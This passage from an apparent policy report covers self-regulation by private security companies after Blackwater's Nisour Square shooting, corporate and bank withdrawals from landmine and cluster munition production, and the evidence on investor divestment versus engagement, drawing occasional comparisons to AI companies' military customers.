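The RAND analysts, the JASON scientists and Meselson all tried to change what a government did. Private security companies had a narrower aim. After a scandal in Iraq, they agreed to rules for their own guards and joined governments and human rights groups in setting up an organisation to monitor compliance.

Private security companies guard embassies, convoys, mines, oil fields and ships, sometimes in war zones. Their business has grown since the end of the Cold War, as Buzatu explains in *Towards an International Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers*. By 2007, tens of thousands of foreign security contractors were working in Iraq, according to ASIS International's *Blackwater USA Banned from Iraq* (2007).

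### Nisour Square

On 16 September 2007 guards from Blackwater, an American company that protected State Department staff, opened fire in Nisour Square in Baghdad. The Iraqi government counted 17 dead. Its interior ministry announced that it had revoked Blackwater's licence, but the company was escorting diplomats again within days. Iraqi courts could not try the guards because Order 17, issued by the American occupation authority, had given contractors immunity. Washington could waive that immunity, but the UN mission in Iraq knew of no waivers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US soldiers*.

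Blackwater belonged to a trade group, the International Peace Operations Association, whose code of conduct covered human rights and the laws of war. On 8 October the association began reviewing whether Blackwater was following the code. Two days later Blackwater quit, as Talking Points Memo (2007) reported. An association spokesman said the company "was unwilling to submit to an investigation", according to The Herald's *Blackwater leaves monitoring group*.

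The review would not have been very demanding. The association's statement, preserved in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 12. Oktober 2007*, describes a check on whether Blackwater's "processes and procedures" were good enough to ensure compliance, but does not mention investigating the shooting.

The association's heaviest penalty was expulsion, so Blackwater lost nothing by leaving first. Its main customer, the State Department, did not require membership and renewed the company's contract the following spring. Blackwater set up its own group, according to the headline of MountainRunner's *Blackwater leaves IPOA and starts its own organization* (2007). The same article reported that the State Department planned to put video cameras in the vehicles of Blackwater's protection teams, the kind of change the trade association could not impose.

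Blackwater lost its State Department work in Iraq in 2009, after the Iraqi government refused it a licence. An American jury convicted four Blackwater guards in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020.

### From Montreux to ISO 18788

The killings also embarrassed the governments that hired contractors. In October 2007 the International Peace Academy, a New York research institute, held a meeting on the problem with money from the Swiss foreign ministry and the International Committee of the Red Cross. According to the academy's press release, *IPA Convenes Expert Consultation on Government Contracting* (2007), contractor misconduct "eventually comes back to hurt whoever is footing the bill".

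Switzerland and the Red Cross were already leading talks among governments, which produced the Montreux Document in September 2008. Seventeen states backed it at first. It sets out what existing law requires of governments when they hire contractors in a war, and when contractors work or are based on their territory. A state cannot escape its duties under the laws of war by paying a company to do the work. The document, which is not a treaty, also recommends some 70 practices, such as looking into a company's past conduct before hiring it.

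Because the Montreux Document addresses states, its supporters wanted something that companies could sign, according to Diplomatic Courier's *An Act of Faith*. In November 2010, 58 companies, including Xe Services (formerly Blackwater), signed the International Code of Conduct in Geneva. The current text, ICoCA's *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (2021), sets rules for personnel on force, detention, torture, sexual abuse and trafficking. Guards may shoot at people only in narrow circumstances, mainly to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

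At first nobody checked whether companies that signed the code followed it. The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) opened in Geneva in September 2013 to do this. More than 700 companies had signed the code by then, but fewer than 150 joined the association at the start. Companies, governments and civil society groups have equal numbers of seats on its board.

Auditors also needed more precise criteria than a code provides. ASIS International, a professional body for the security industry, published the standard PSC.1 in 2012 with the Pentagon's support, and an international version, ISO 18788, followed in 2015. Both are management standards that require a company to assess the risks its work poses to other people, train and vet its guards, record incidents, investigate complaints and correct what went wrong.

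| Instrument | Who signs up | What it asks for | Who checks | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreux Document (2008) | Governments | Respect for existing law; careful hiring and oversight | Nobody | None |
| International Code of Conduct (2010) | Companies | Limits on force and abuse; vetting, training, complaints procedures | Nobody at first; ICoCA since 2013 | None at first; now expulsion from ICoCA |
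| ICoCA (2013) | Companies, governments, civil society groups | Companies follow the Code and accept monitoring; governments promote it when they buy | ICoCA's staff and board | Expulsion |
| PSC.1 (2012) and ISO 18788 (2015) | Companies | A working management system | Outside auditors, whom the company pays | Loss of the certificate |

ICoCA relies on these audits. Its board decides which standards are consistent with the Code and what extra information on human rights a company must supply, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *General Assembly of Intl Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers*. ICoCA (2025) relied on an ISO 18788 audit when it certified SGA Security, an East African company. It certified that the company's "systems and policies" meet the Code's principles, which is a narrower claim than saying its guards behave well.

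### Customers as enforcers

David Isenberg, who had written a book about contractors in Iraq, said in a 2011 interview that the Code could be meaningful only if governments wrote it into their contracts. For the United States, he said, that meant changing the federal procurement rules (reproduced in UCI School of Social Sciences, *The future of private forces*).

The Pentagon's procurement rules now require companies that do armed security work in its overseas operations to comply with PSC.1 or ISO 18788. In 2013 the State Department said it planned to require ICoCA membership from bidders for its next big contract to protect diplomats, and Britain's Foreign Office has set similar conditions for its guards. ICoCA's *Articles of Association* commits member governments to promoting the Code in their contracting.

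A company in Blackwater's position could still leave, but it would now lose the right to bid for some of its most valuable work. In the game described earlier, the customer has lowered E, the value of leaving. This penalty strengthens the rules, whereas the Pentagon's penalty against Anthropic was a way to avoid them.

Private customers have had the same effect. ICoCA's membership in Uganda rose because companies wanted to bid for work on the East African Crude Oil Pipeline, where every security company has to be a member, according to ICoCA's *Q4 Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). In April 2026, staff told a board member that ICoCA's growth was "largely driven by tendering requirements", especially in Iraq and Somalia. ICoCA's *Q1 2026 Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) also mention Swiss embassies that require certification, and some companies that joined because they agreed with the association's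 aims.

This kind of enforcement works only to the extent that customers demand it. In ICoCA's *Q2 2025 Board Meeting Minutes* (2026), board members worry about clients who buy purely on price. Some companies stay in ICoCA's lowest tier because no customer asks for more, or because they cannot manage an ISO audit. Certified companies also subcontract work to smaller firms, and ICoCA wants closer oversight of those relationships.

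Companies can also press for an easier or more convenient standard. One asked ICoCA to recognise a Chinese national standard that overlaps with ISO 18788 by 95 per cent. The remaining differences are important because the Chinese text replaces references to international law and to bodies like ICoCA with Chinese equivalents. ICoCA's *Q3 2025 Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) report that its compliance committee split five to one over the request, but do not record which side won.

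### ICoCA's record

By April 2026 ICoCA included ten governments and 189 companies, just over half of them fully certified. The most recent full account, ICoCA's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025), covers the year to October 2025, when ICoCA included 177 companies: 85 certified, 22 in transition towards certification and 70 affiliates, the lowest tier. They worked in 106 countries and sea areas.

In 2025, ICoCA received nine complaints against security companies, was following up seven compliance concerns, and expelled no members. It turned away another nine complaints because they were about other kinds of organisation.

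Nine complaints is very few for an industry that carries guns in some of the world's most dangerous places. Members might behave well, but many of the people living near a guarded mine have probably never heard of ICoCA. In October 2025, its board backed a change to the Code that would let companies take complaints by means other than a website, partly because few people in many countries use the internet.

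The absence of expulsions is also hard to interpret. Expelling a company ends ICoCA's influence over it, so keeping a bad member and pressing it to improve can be the better choice. Companies can also leave an association before it expels them, as Blackwater did in 2007.

ICoCA has few resources to gather information itself. In 2024 it had about ten full-time staff and an income of 1.76 million Swiss francs, of which governments gave a little over half and the companies it oversees paid about 39 per cent. American funding fell from about 353,000 francs in 2022 (ICoCA, *2023-2024 Annual Report*, 2024) to 108,000 in 2024. ICoCA does not list the United States among its funders for 2025, though its *Promoting Responsible Private Security* still listed the country as a member government in November 2026.

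### Whether guards behave differently

Deborah Avant, a political scientist, is among the more favourable researchers. She credits the Swiss-led talks with bringing the system about. American power does not explain it well, because the United States at first showed no interest in international coordination. The talks brought companies, officials and campaigners together and produced ideas that the participants found useful enough to "buy into", according to the summary in Women Also Know Stuff's *Deborah Avant*.

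Avant's *Governance Shifts in Security* compares the private security industry with the small arms trade. In security, the new schemes link governments, markets and campaign networks, and have overtaken an older system built on laws against mercenaries. In small arms, governments coordinate less, opposing networks fight each other, and markets play little part. The comparison supports the idea that customers and markets matter, though the two industries differ in many other ways.

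Critics doubt that the system does what its supporters hope. In *Choice, Voice, and Exit* (2016), Elke Krahmann drew on Hirschman's ideas and doubted that customers have enough power over security companies to make self-regulation work. Sabaratnam, introducing a symposium on Avant's work, asks whose interests such frameworks serve and what they rule out. A code can help an industry grow by making it respectable, whether or not the code reduces shootings by guards.

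Neither side bases its argument on a count of shootings. Measuring the code's effect on shootings would require incident records from the same companies before and after certification, and from similar companies that never joined. Careful companies are more likely to join, and certified ones have to record incidents that others can ignore, so a simple comparison could make the code look better or worse than it is. In Iraq, the American withdrawal in 2011 changed the guards' work at about the same time as the codes were introduced. On the first of the three tests, the evidence is good that companies changed their paperwork, training requirements and complaints procedures, but much weaker on how guards behave at checkpoints.

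### Decisions the codes do not reach

In December 2024 ICoCA carried out its first field-based review, at Barrick's North Mara gold mine in Tanzania, after UN human rights experts had raised allegations of abuse there. The mine is guarded by SGA, the ICoCA member with the ISO-based certificate. ICoCA's staff interviewed guards, managers, police and local people, and found no credible evidence that SGA had taken part in abuses. But they had no authority to investigate the public forces that also provide security around the mine, so the review did not settle whether people nearby were safe.

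The same limit applies in war. A severe example is the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, which distributed food in Gaza in 2025 with American and Israeli backing. The Intercept (2025) identifies its lead contractor as Safe Reach Solutions, which a former CIA employee had founded. Another American company, UG Solutions, supplied armed guards. The foundation hired both companies even though neither appears to have belonged to ICoCA.

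A former contractor told Israeli television that he had seen guards fire on unarmed people seeking food, and Associated Press reporting supported claims that guards used live ammunition and stun grenades, according to Middle East Eye. The Code covers such conduct, so the victims might have had somewhere to complain if the guards' employer had been a member. Swiss law requires any company, member or not, that wants to offer security services abroad from Switzerland to notify the authorities first. The authorities received 82 declarations in 2025, issued no bans and filed two criminal complaints, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Private security services provided abroad in 2025* (2026).

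Perfect discipline among the guards would not have removed the larger danger, which came from Israeli troops stationed in the areas people crossed to reach the food. The troops opened fire and killed hundreds, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. The Israeli military says its soldiers were responding to threats and controlling crowds. No company code governs those soldiers, or the decision to hand out food where they were deployed. An AI lab's usage policy is more ambitious because it tries to restrict what the customer does.

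The Montreux Document addresses governments. A factsheet on PNGO Portal (2025), a Palestinian NGO site, argues that the foundation's whole model contradicted the document, but no official body hears complaints under it. Governments at the UN have been discussing an international framework for the industry but have not decided whether it will be binding. ICoCA (2025) welcomed the latest draft in April 2025.

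The Code gives a company grounds to refuse an assignment that would involve its guards in more serious harm. Refusing works only if the customer cannot hire another company. *New Humanitarian Actors* (2026), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes governments funding for-profit aid contractors that generally show no apparent regard for humanitarian norms. The foundation closed after the ceasefire of October 2025. In 2026 UG Solutions was in talks with the Board of Peace, the body President Trump set up to oversee Gaza, about working there again.

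## Companies and banks that withdrew from landmines and cluster munitions

Private security companies kept their contracts and accepted rules on how to carry them out, but campaigners against landmines, and later cluster munitions, wanted arms makers to stop producing the weapons altogether. They also asked banks to stop financing companies that refused. Quite a few companies and banks agreed, but governments were turning against the same weapons at the time, so it is hard to tell how much effect the companies' decisions had.

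An antipersonnel mine explodes when anyone, soldier or civilian, steps on it or catches a tripwire, and it can stay live for decades. *Fields of Nightmares* (Hogendoorn, 1998) put the toll at more than 26,000 people a year, most of them civilians and nearly all of them hurt after the fighting had ended.

### The component makers

Hogendoorn worked for Human Rights Watch, which had identified 47 American companies with a past role in making antipersonnel mines, their parts or their delivery systems. In 1997 it asked all 47 to renounce any future involvement. Nineteen agreed, sixteen replied without agreeing, and twelve never replied.

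*Meet the people who make land mines*, published when 17 companies had agreed, names Motorola, Hughes Aircraft and Olin Ordnance among them. Most of the companies on the list made parts, such as computer chips, that another contractor built into mines. Giving up this work cost them very little. Alliant Techsystems, the main American manufacturer, and its subsidiary Accudyne won about $486 million of Pentagon contracts for antipersonnel and antitank mines between 1985 and 1995, or nearly $50 million a year. By comparison, Motorola's total sales in 1997 were about $30 billion.

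The companies with more to lose mostly refused to renounce work on mines. Accudyne's plant assembled a large part of each mine. Its spokesman said it had stopped making antipersonnel mines that May, but neither Accudyne nor Alliant would promise not to start again. Alliant told Human Rights Watch that it was "irresponsible to imply in any way" that companies like it had contributed to the problem, and that campaigners should go after governments that broke international law. Raytheon said it was "generally not our practice to broadly and formally renounce participation in businesses". General Electric replied that it knew of no active contracts, but it never answered the question about future ones.

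Alliant was right that governments mattered, because they had acted first. The United States exported 4.4 million antipersonnel mines to at least 34 countries between 1969 and 1992, and then stopped. The Congressional Research Service's *Landmines* attributes the halt to Congress, which prohibited American companies from exporting them. Domestic orders had stopped too, so the nineteen companies were giving up the right to bid for work that was not available. American forces had 14 million antipersonnel mines in storage, and according to Hogendoorn nobody in the United States seemed to be making more because the stockpiles were full.

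In October 1996, Canada invited other governments to negotiate a ban. More than 120 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in December 1997, including 33 that had once produced mines. The United States did not sign. It had proposed five amendments that would have weakened the text, according to the Institute for Policy Studies, and the other governments rejected them.

The companies' promises could still have mattered later, as Human Rights Watch intended, if the Pentagon had run down its stocks and looked for suppliers. But such a promise may not survive the sale of the company that made it. Raytheon, which had refused to make one, bought Hughes's defense business in the same month that governments signed the treaty. A chip maker also can't track every chip it sells, so the most it can promise is not to knowingly supply a mine factory.

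The United States has not made antipersonnel mines since 1997, and Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaigners' annual survey, does not list it among the twelve producing countries. The case passes the first test, since practice changed and has stayed changed for nearly thirty years. The second test is harder to pass, because there is no public record of the Pentagon wanting new mines and failing to find a manufacturer. Full stockpiles explain the early years, and later administrations had political reasons to stay close to a treaty that most of their allies had joined. The Clinton administration even planned to join in 2006 if the Pentagon found alternatives, a policy Human Rights Watch still cited in 2001 (*U.S. Also Bears Responsibility, Landmines Crisis*, reprinted by Scoop). The component makers' campaign probably did more to publicise the issue than to limit supply.

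### Cluster munitions and the banks

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives over a wide area. Many of these fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. Norway and some like-minded governments started negotiations on a ban in late 2006, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025). Governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008, and it came into force in August 2010. Members may not use, make, transfer or stockpile the weapons, and have eight years to destroy those they hold.

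The convention also forbids members to assist anyone else in doing these things. Governments disagree about whether buying a producer's shares counts as assistance. Belgium treated it as assistance even before the convention existed, and in 2007 became the first country to ban investment in cluster munition makers. Ten others have followed, including Ireland, New Zealand, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Italy. Their laws have gaps. The Dutch rule, for instance, lets a fund track a share index as long as the banned companies make up less than 5 per cent of it, as they do in practically any broad index.

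To obey such laws, banks had to know which companies to avoid. In 2009 PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, began publishing lists of the producers, the institutions financing them, and the institutions with good policies against financing them. In 2017 it counted 166 institutions with $31 billion in six producers, and by the end of 2018 it counted 88 with $9 billion in seven.

The apparent collapse in financing may partly reflect changes to the list, since American companies with widely held shares came off it in between. A bank that had lent to one of them could disappear from PAX's count without changing its behaviour. The totals also cover investment in whole companies, most of which earned nearly all their money from other business.

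Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, was among the first big investors to sell. It excluded Singapore Technologies Engineering in 2002 over landmines and several large American contractors in 2005 over cluster munitions. It excluded Textron, the American maker of Cessna aircraft and Bell helicopters, in early 2009. (Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions in November 2025 while the government reviews the rules.) Singapore Technologies Engineering and Textron both eventually stopped making cluster munitions, so they are the best cases for testing whether investors' pressure worked.

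### Singapore Technologies Engineering, 2015

Singapore has never joined either treaty. In the 1990s Hogendoorn counted it among the most significant mine producers in the developing world. A state-controlled company, Chartered Industries, made copies of two Italian mine designs. It later became part of Singapore Technologies Engineering, in which the state investment company Temasek holds about half the shares.

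In November 2015 the company wrote to PAX that it was "no longer in the business of designing, producing and selling" antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions. The statement does not explain the decision, so the reasons have to be inferred from the circumstances. Singapore had stopped exporting mines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in 2008, which left its own armed forces as the company's only possible customer. The company also had a large civilian business in aircraft maintenance and electronics, and foreign shareholders who read exclusion lists. Cluster munitions were bringing in little money and driving investors away.

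Investor pressure plausibly deserves some of the credit. The company chose to tell PAX, which compiled the lists, about its decision, and there was no public fight over its sales that would explain the decision instead. Still, by then it had been on Norway's exclusion list for thirteen years. Exclusion seems to have worked only after the export ban had made the product nearly worthless.

The Singaporean government made no matching promise. UN News (2025) still listed Singapore among 17 countries that make cluster munitions or reserve the right to.

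### Textron, 2016

Textron made the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a bomb that releases ten canisters, each of which throws out four small warheads. Each warhead scans for the heat and shape of a vehicle, fires if it detects one, and is supposed to destroy itself if it doesn't. Textron argued that a weapon this discriminating should not be classed with older cluster bombs. The convention exempts some sensor weapons, but only those with fewer than ten submunitions, and this one had forty.

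The US Air Force had stopped buying the weapon years before, so Textron depended on foreign customers. Saudi Arabia ordered 1,300 for $641 million in 2013. A 2009 US law allowed exports only of cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded, and Textron said its weapon met this standard. After Saudi Arabia used it in Yemen, Human Rights Watch investigators photographed warheads that had neither fired nor self-destructed, some near villages.

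In May 2016 the Obama administration held up further transfers to Saudi Arabia. The following month the House of Representatives came within 12 votes of banning them. At the end of August Textron said it would stop production, citing falling orders. Its spokesman explained that foreign sales needed approval from both the administration and Congress: "The current political environment has made it difficult to obtain these approvals."

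By its own account, Textron left because its government would not let it sell. A company has some reason to play down pressure from activists, since admitting to it invites more, but the dates support this explanation. Textron kept producing and taking orders during more than seven years on Norway's exclusion list, then stopped about three months after the administration blocked sales to its best-known customer.

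The campaigners still contributed, though they seem to have influenced Textron more through Congress than through its shareholders. Officials held up the sales because evidence from Yemen had made them embarrassing, and much of that evidence came from the organisations that had been lobbying the banks.

### What the United States did without them

Textron was the last American company known to be making cluster munitions, but the Pentagon kept its existing weapons after Textron withdrew. In 2008 the Pentagon had promised that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that met the 1 per cent standard. In November 2017, fifteen months after Textron announced its withdrawal, the Pentagon dropped the deadline because it had no adequate replacement.

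The United States drew on its old stocks to supply Ukraine, announcing at least seven transfers of cluster munitions between July 2023 and October 2024, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine almost 50,000 more, which were made in America and held by Türkiye. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the latest Cluster Munition Monitor, adds that the companies handling the transfer would be from Türkiye, the United States and Bulgaria, which belongs to the convention.

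The Pentagon has also found a new manufacturer. In September 2025 it signed a three-year contract for cluster munitions from Israel, which had announced in 2020 that its last known producer had stopped making them (Mines Action Canada, 2026). The Israeli state owns the new supplier, Tomer, so a Norwegian fund cannot divest from it. The Monitor also found signs that the United States intends to resume production itself. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the convention. Only Russia also voted against the resolution, while 138 countries voted in favour.

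President Obama restricted American use of landmines to the Korean peninsula in 2014, President Trump removed the restriction in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022. Biden then sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in 2024. Landmine Monitor (2025) reported that this broke a 32-year export moratorium. In December 2025 the Washington Post reported that Hegseth had cancelled Biden's restriction. The Pentagon has far fewer mines than it did, and officials have put its stockpile at about 3 million.

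### The European withdrawals

Until 2025, no country had left the Mine Ban Treaty or the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left the Mine Ban Treaty in December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. In *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, Abramson (2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five governments gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as their reason. Ukraine, which is still a member of the Mine Ban Treaty, has tried to suspend its obligations during the war, which the treaty doesn't allow.

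The departing governments want to acquire mines as well as regain the right to have them. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland and Finland plan to make millions of mines. According to a Reuters report relayed by Common Dreams, Poland's foreign ministry said production could begin as soon as the country's withdrawal took effect, and the government was considering exports to Ukraine. Brussels Signal (2025) reported that Lithuania planned to produce its own mines in cooperation with Finland.

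Finland's plans are the most detailed. Its armed forces want to buy a million mines from Finnish companies, starting in 2028, and have set aside about €100 million. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the army's inspector of engineers, told the news agency STT that around half a dozen companies could do the work and that several were willing (Demokraatti, *Puolustusvoimat*, 2026). Some already make explosive charges and shells, while others are ordinary machine shops. The army has not signed any contracts and is not offering subsidies to start production.

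New companies and state-owned ones are taking the orders for these weapons. Motorola, Textron and Singapore Technologies Engineering left the business, and there is no public sign that any of them has returned. If making mines still carried a serious stigma in Finland, the army would presumably have had more trouble finding willing suppliers.

The treaty still limits Finland's options. Mikkonen's army is buying at home partly because it has few foreign sellers, since most of the countries that Finland normally buys weapons from remain in the treaty and cannot make mines for anyone. Finland destroyed its stock after joining in 2012, so it will have spent at least two years outside the treaty before its factories deliver a mine. If the whole budget goes on the first million mines, each will cost about €100, several times the $27.47 that Hogendoorn gave as the price of an American claymore in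 the 1990s.

### Why it worked as well as it did

Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). That is about a quarter of the estimate for the mid-1990s, although the older figure was a rough guess and the new one includes only recorded cases. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that no member of the cluster munitions convention has demonstrably used the weapons since governments adopted the treaty, and that 42 members have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions. Few other campaigns against a weapon have done as well, and this one included refusals by companies.

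Withdrawal was easier because a mine has only one use. A manufacturer could close one production line and keep the rest of its business, a bank could check a company against a list, and anyone could tell whether they had kept their promises. Withdrawal was harder for chip makers, whose chips also went into many other products. A frontier AI model is much more like Motorola's chip than Alliant's mine, because the same model can summarise a report or suggest a target.

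The harm was also easy to see and to trace, since a dud in a Yemeni field could have the maker's part number on it. Many of the victims were farmers and children in countries at peace, so governments could hardly defend their injuries as a military necessity.

The treaties had the most effect. Of the 18 countries that have stopped making cluster munitions, all but Argentina belong to the convention. A treaty gave campaigners a definition to hold companies to and gave banks a legal reason to exclude them. It also bound every supplier in a member country at once, so companies could no longer use the usual excuse that a competitor would take the order. In countries that did not join, such as Singapore and the United States, a company's decision to stop removed one supplier, but the government was still free to find another.

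Governments accepted all this because they thought they were giving up little. In 1997 most European armies did not expect to defend a long land border, and the United States had millions of mines in storage regardless of what its companies promised. Nixon had likewise renounced biological weapons when his staff could find no clear military use for them. The war in Ukraine changed that calculation for Russia's neighbours. Mikkonen says that Finnish officers talked to Ukrainians about the mines they used and how these affected the fighting, and that what the officers learned was one reason Finland left the treaty.

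## Investor engagement versus divestment

Norway's wealth fund and many banks refused to own shares in cluster munition makers. An investor who objects to a company's conduct can also keep the shares and press for change through votes and private talks with managers, which investors call engagement. Divestment and engagement correspond roughly to Hirschman's exit and voice, and economists have much more data on them than anyone has on military suppliers. Since 2025, the companies in dispute have included Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which sell cloud computing and AI to armed forces.

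### Why selling shares changes so little

When an investor sells shares on the stock market, the company loses no money, because somebody else buys them. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, describe two ways the sale might still matter. The new owners could push the company to behave better, but this is unlikely, since people who sell for ethical reasons probably care more about its behavior than the buyers do. The sale could also lower the share price. A lower price raises the company's cost of capital, the return that investors require for holding its shares, so some projects no longer earn enough to be worth starting.

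Their estimate of this second effect depends on the share of investors' wealth that avoids the targeted companies (s), those companies' share of the stock market (d), and the correlation between their returns and everyone else's (ρ). In the textbook model of share prices, the capital asset pricing model, the inputs combine like this if the targeted shares are about as volatile as the market:

Rise in cost of capital = P × d × s/(1 − s) × (1 − ρ²)

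P is the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds. The term s/(1 − s) grows as more investors leave, because those who remain have to hold the shares the others sold. The last term measures how far the targeted shares differ from the rest. If the two groups always moved together, ρ would be 1 and the expression would be zero, since investors would swap one for the other without needing a discount.

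Berk and van Binsbergen put s at under 2 per cent for the United States and d at about a quarter, and they find a very high correlation. With s at 2 per cent, and illustrative values of 6 per cent for P and 0.93 for ρ, the result is 6% × 0.25 × 0.0204 × 0.135, or about 0.004 per cent. That is 0.4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Berk and van Binsbergen's baseline estimate is 0.44 basis points.

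Suppose a company is deciding whether to spend $100 million on a project that would earn $8.5 million a year indefinitely. If its cost of capital is 8 per cent, the project is worth $8.5 million divided by 0.08, or $106.25 million, so the company goes ahead.

| Investors who refuse to hold the shares | Rise in cost of capital | Value of the project |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 basis points | $106.2 million |
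| 50% | 20 basis points | $103.6 million |
| 80% | 81 basis points | $96.5 million |

The company cancels only in the last row. Berk and van Binsbergen likewise conclude that socially responsible investors would need over 80 per cent of the market to have a significant effect.

The calculation leaves out stigma, which is much harder to measure than a change in the share price. A well-publicised sale might embarrass managers, put off recruits or give politicians a reason to act, even if the share price doesn't move.

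### Evidence from boycotts

The best-known divestment campaign was the one against apartheid. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, looked at how share prices moved when American pension funds announced they would sell, when Congress passed sanctions, and when companies left South Africa. They found little discernible effect on the companies or on South African markets, and concluded that investors had treated the boycott as a "sideshow".

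One reply is to look at lending instead of share prices. In the summer of 1985 Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. The rand collapsed, and by September the government had suspended repayments on much of its foreign debt. The banks were worried about being repaid as well as about protesters, so this is not a clear case of refusing on moral grounds. But a borrower has to replace the money that banks refuse to lend, while selling shares only changes who owns them.

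Hong and Kacperczyk (2009) found a much bigger effect in *The Price of Sin*. They studied American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies, which many pension funds and universities avoid. Institutions owned about 23 per cent of the typical "sin" company, against 28 per cent of comparable ones. Between 1965 and 2006, sin shares returned about 0.26 percentage points a month more than their peers, or around 3 percentage points a year, which suggests that avoiding the shares had made them cheap. Blitz and Fabozzi (2017) replied in *Sin Stocks Revisited* that the extra return disappears once you account for how profitable these companies are and how cautiously they invest. Hong and Kacperczyk left arms makers out of their main sample because it was not clear that Americans regarded them as sinful.

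More recent work is just as divided. Berk and van Binsbergen tested their formula on companies entering and leaving the index tracked by the largest American social index fund, and found that the changes barely moved prices. In *Climate Capitalists*, Gormsen, Huber and Oh (2023) instead studied managers' beliefs, using the cost of capital that companies mentioned in calls with investors. They found that since 2016 green companies had put their cost of capital about one percentage point lower than polluting companies had. If managers use those figures to choose projects, sustainable investing could affect what companies build even though its effect on share prices is tiny.

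Divestment might not affect companies in the way investors want. Hartzmark and Shue, in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, tracked emissions at more than 3,000 large companies between 2002 and 2020. The average polluting company emitted 261 times as much per dollar of revenue as the average green one, so green companies had almost nothing left to cut. When financing became more expensive for polluting companies, they emitted more per dollar of revenue. A company short of cash tends to keep its old plant running and put off buying cleaner equipment that pays for itself slowly.

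The climate responds to total emissions, however, and a polluter with cheap capital might emit less per dollar of sales but more in total because it sells more. Green and Vallee (2022) studied another case of lenders refusing new money, banks that stopped lending to coal companies, and found some support for denying polluters capital. The companies most exposed to these policies borrowed less and were more likely to close coal plants.

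### When votes work better

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, compare divestment and boycotts with shareholder votes in a formal model. If most investors care even slightly about other people, voting produces the best outcome for society, while divestment and boycotts do so only if everybody cares a lot.

The reason is easier to see with invented numbers. A company makes an extra $10 million from a practice that does $50 million of harm to other people. A shareholder who owns 0.01 per cent of the company would lose $1,000 if the practice stopped. She is not very altruistic, and values a dollar belonging to someone else at a tenth of a cent. Stopping would leave everyone else about $40 million better off, which is worth $40,000 to her. So if she thinks her vote might decide the matter, she votes to stop, and so does any other shareholder in her position. If she sells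 her shares instead, the buyer may not care about the harm, and the practice continues.

When most investors are purely selfish, votes fail and exit works better, although neither generally gives the best result. An earlier version of the paper, *Exit vs. Voice* (2020), adds that exit can leave everyone worse off than if all investors had been selfish, because the factors that make an individual want to join a boycott differ from those that would make it useful.

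The model assumes that a majority vote binds the company and that shareholders agree on what counts as harm. Both assumptions often fail for military AI, because most American shareholder proposals are advisory and many investors think a better-equipped army is a benefit.

*Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) provides the most useful evidence on private engagement. It uses the records of one large institutional investor that approached 613 American companies 2,152 times between 1999 and 2009 about environmental, social and governance problems. By the investor's own criteria, 18 per cent of the approaches succeeded. Share prices rose by about 7 per cent more than expected in the year after a successful approach, and did not react to failed ones.

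An 18 per cent success rate is respectable for a low-cost approach like sending a letter and holding some meetings. But the investor chose companies it thought it could persuade, and companies that agree to a request may already be better run, which could explain the higher returns. Many of the requests also suited both sides, since better disclosure or governance can be good for profits, while giving up a defense contract normally isn't.

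### Shareholder votes on military customers

Microsoft shareholders vote on 8 December 2026 on a proposal asking the company to report how well it detects when customers, including armed forces, use its AI and cloud services to abuse human rights. Over 26 per cent supported it in 2025, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement from the campaign behind the proposal. An order of Catholic nuns is leading 55 other shareholders, who together own more than $300 million of Microsoft shares. The filers held $80 million in 2025, but even the new total is a tiny fraction of a company worth trillions.

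Microsoft did respond to some of their concerns. In June 2026 it published a summary of its review into the Israeli military's use of its cloud, which had found that the military was storing mass surveillance data on Palestinians. The filers complain that the summary doesn't explain how Microsoft investigated or whether the data helped choose targets in Gaza, and that it sets no deadlines for improvements. Microsoft had opened the review after press reports several months before the vote, so the vote did not cause it. The vote may have made the company more willing to publish something, but there is no way to check.

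Alphabet's shareholders have been less sympathetic. A proposal for an independent report on customers' use of its products for surveillance, censorship or military purposes got 4.5 per cent of the vote, according to PRI's shareholder-vote database entry, *Report on Human Rights Risks in Conflict-Affected and High-Risk Areas*. The board opposed all ten shareholder proposals on Alphabet's June 2026 ballot, and all of them failed. Several were about AI, but Boardroom Alpha's *Alphabet Inc* lists none on military customers.

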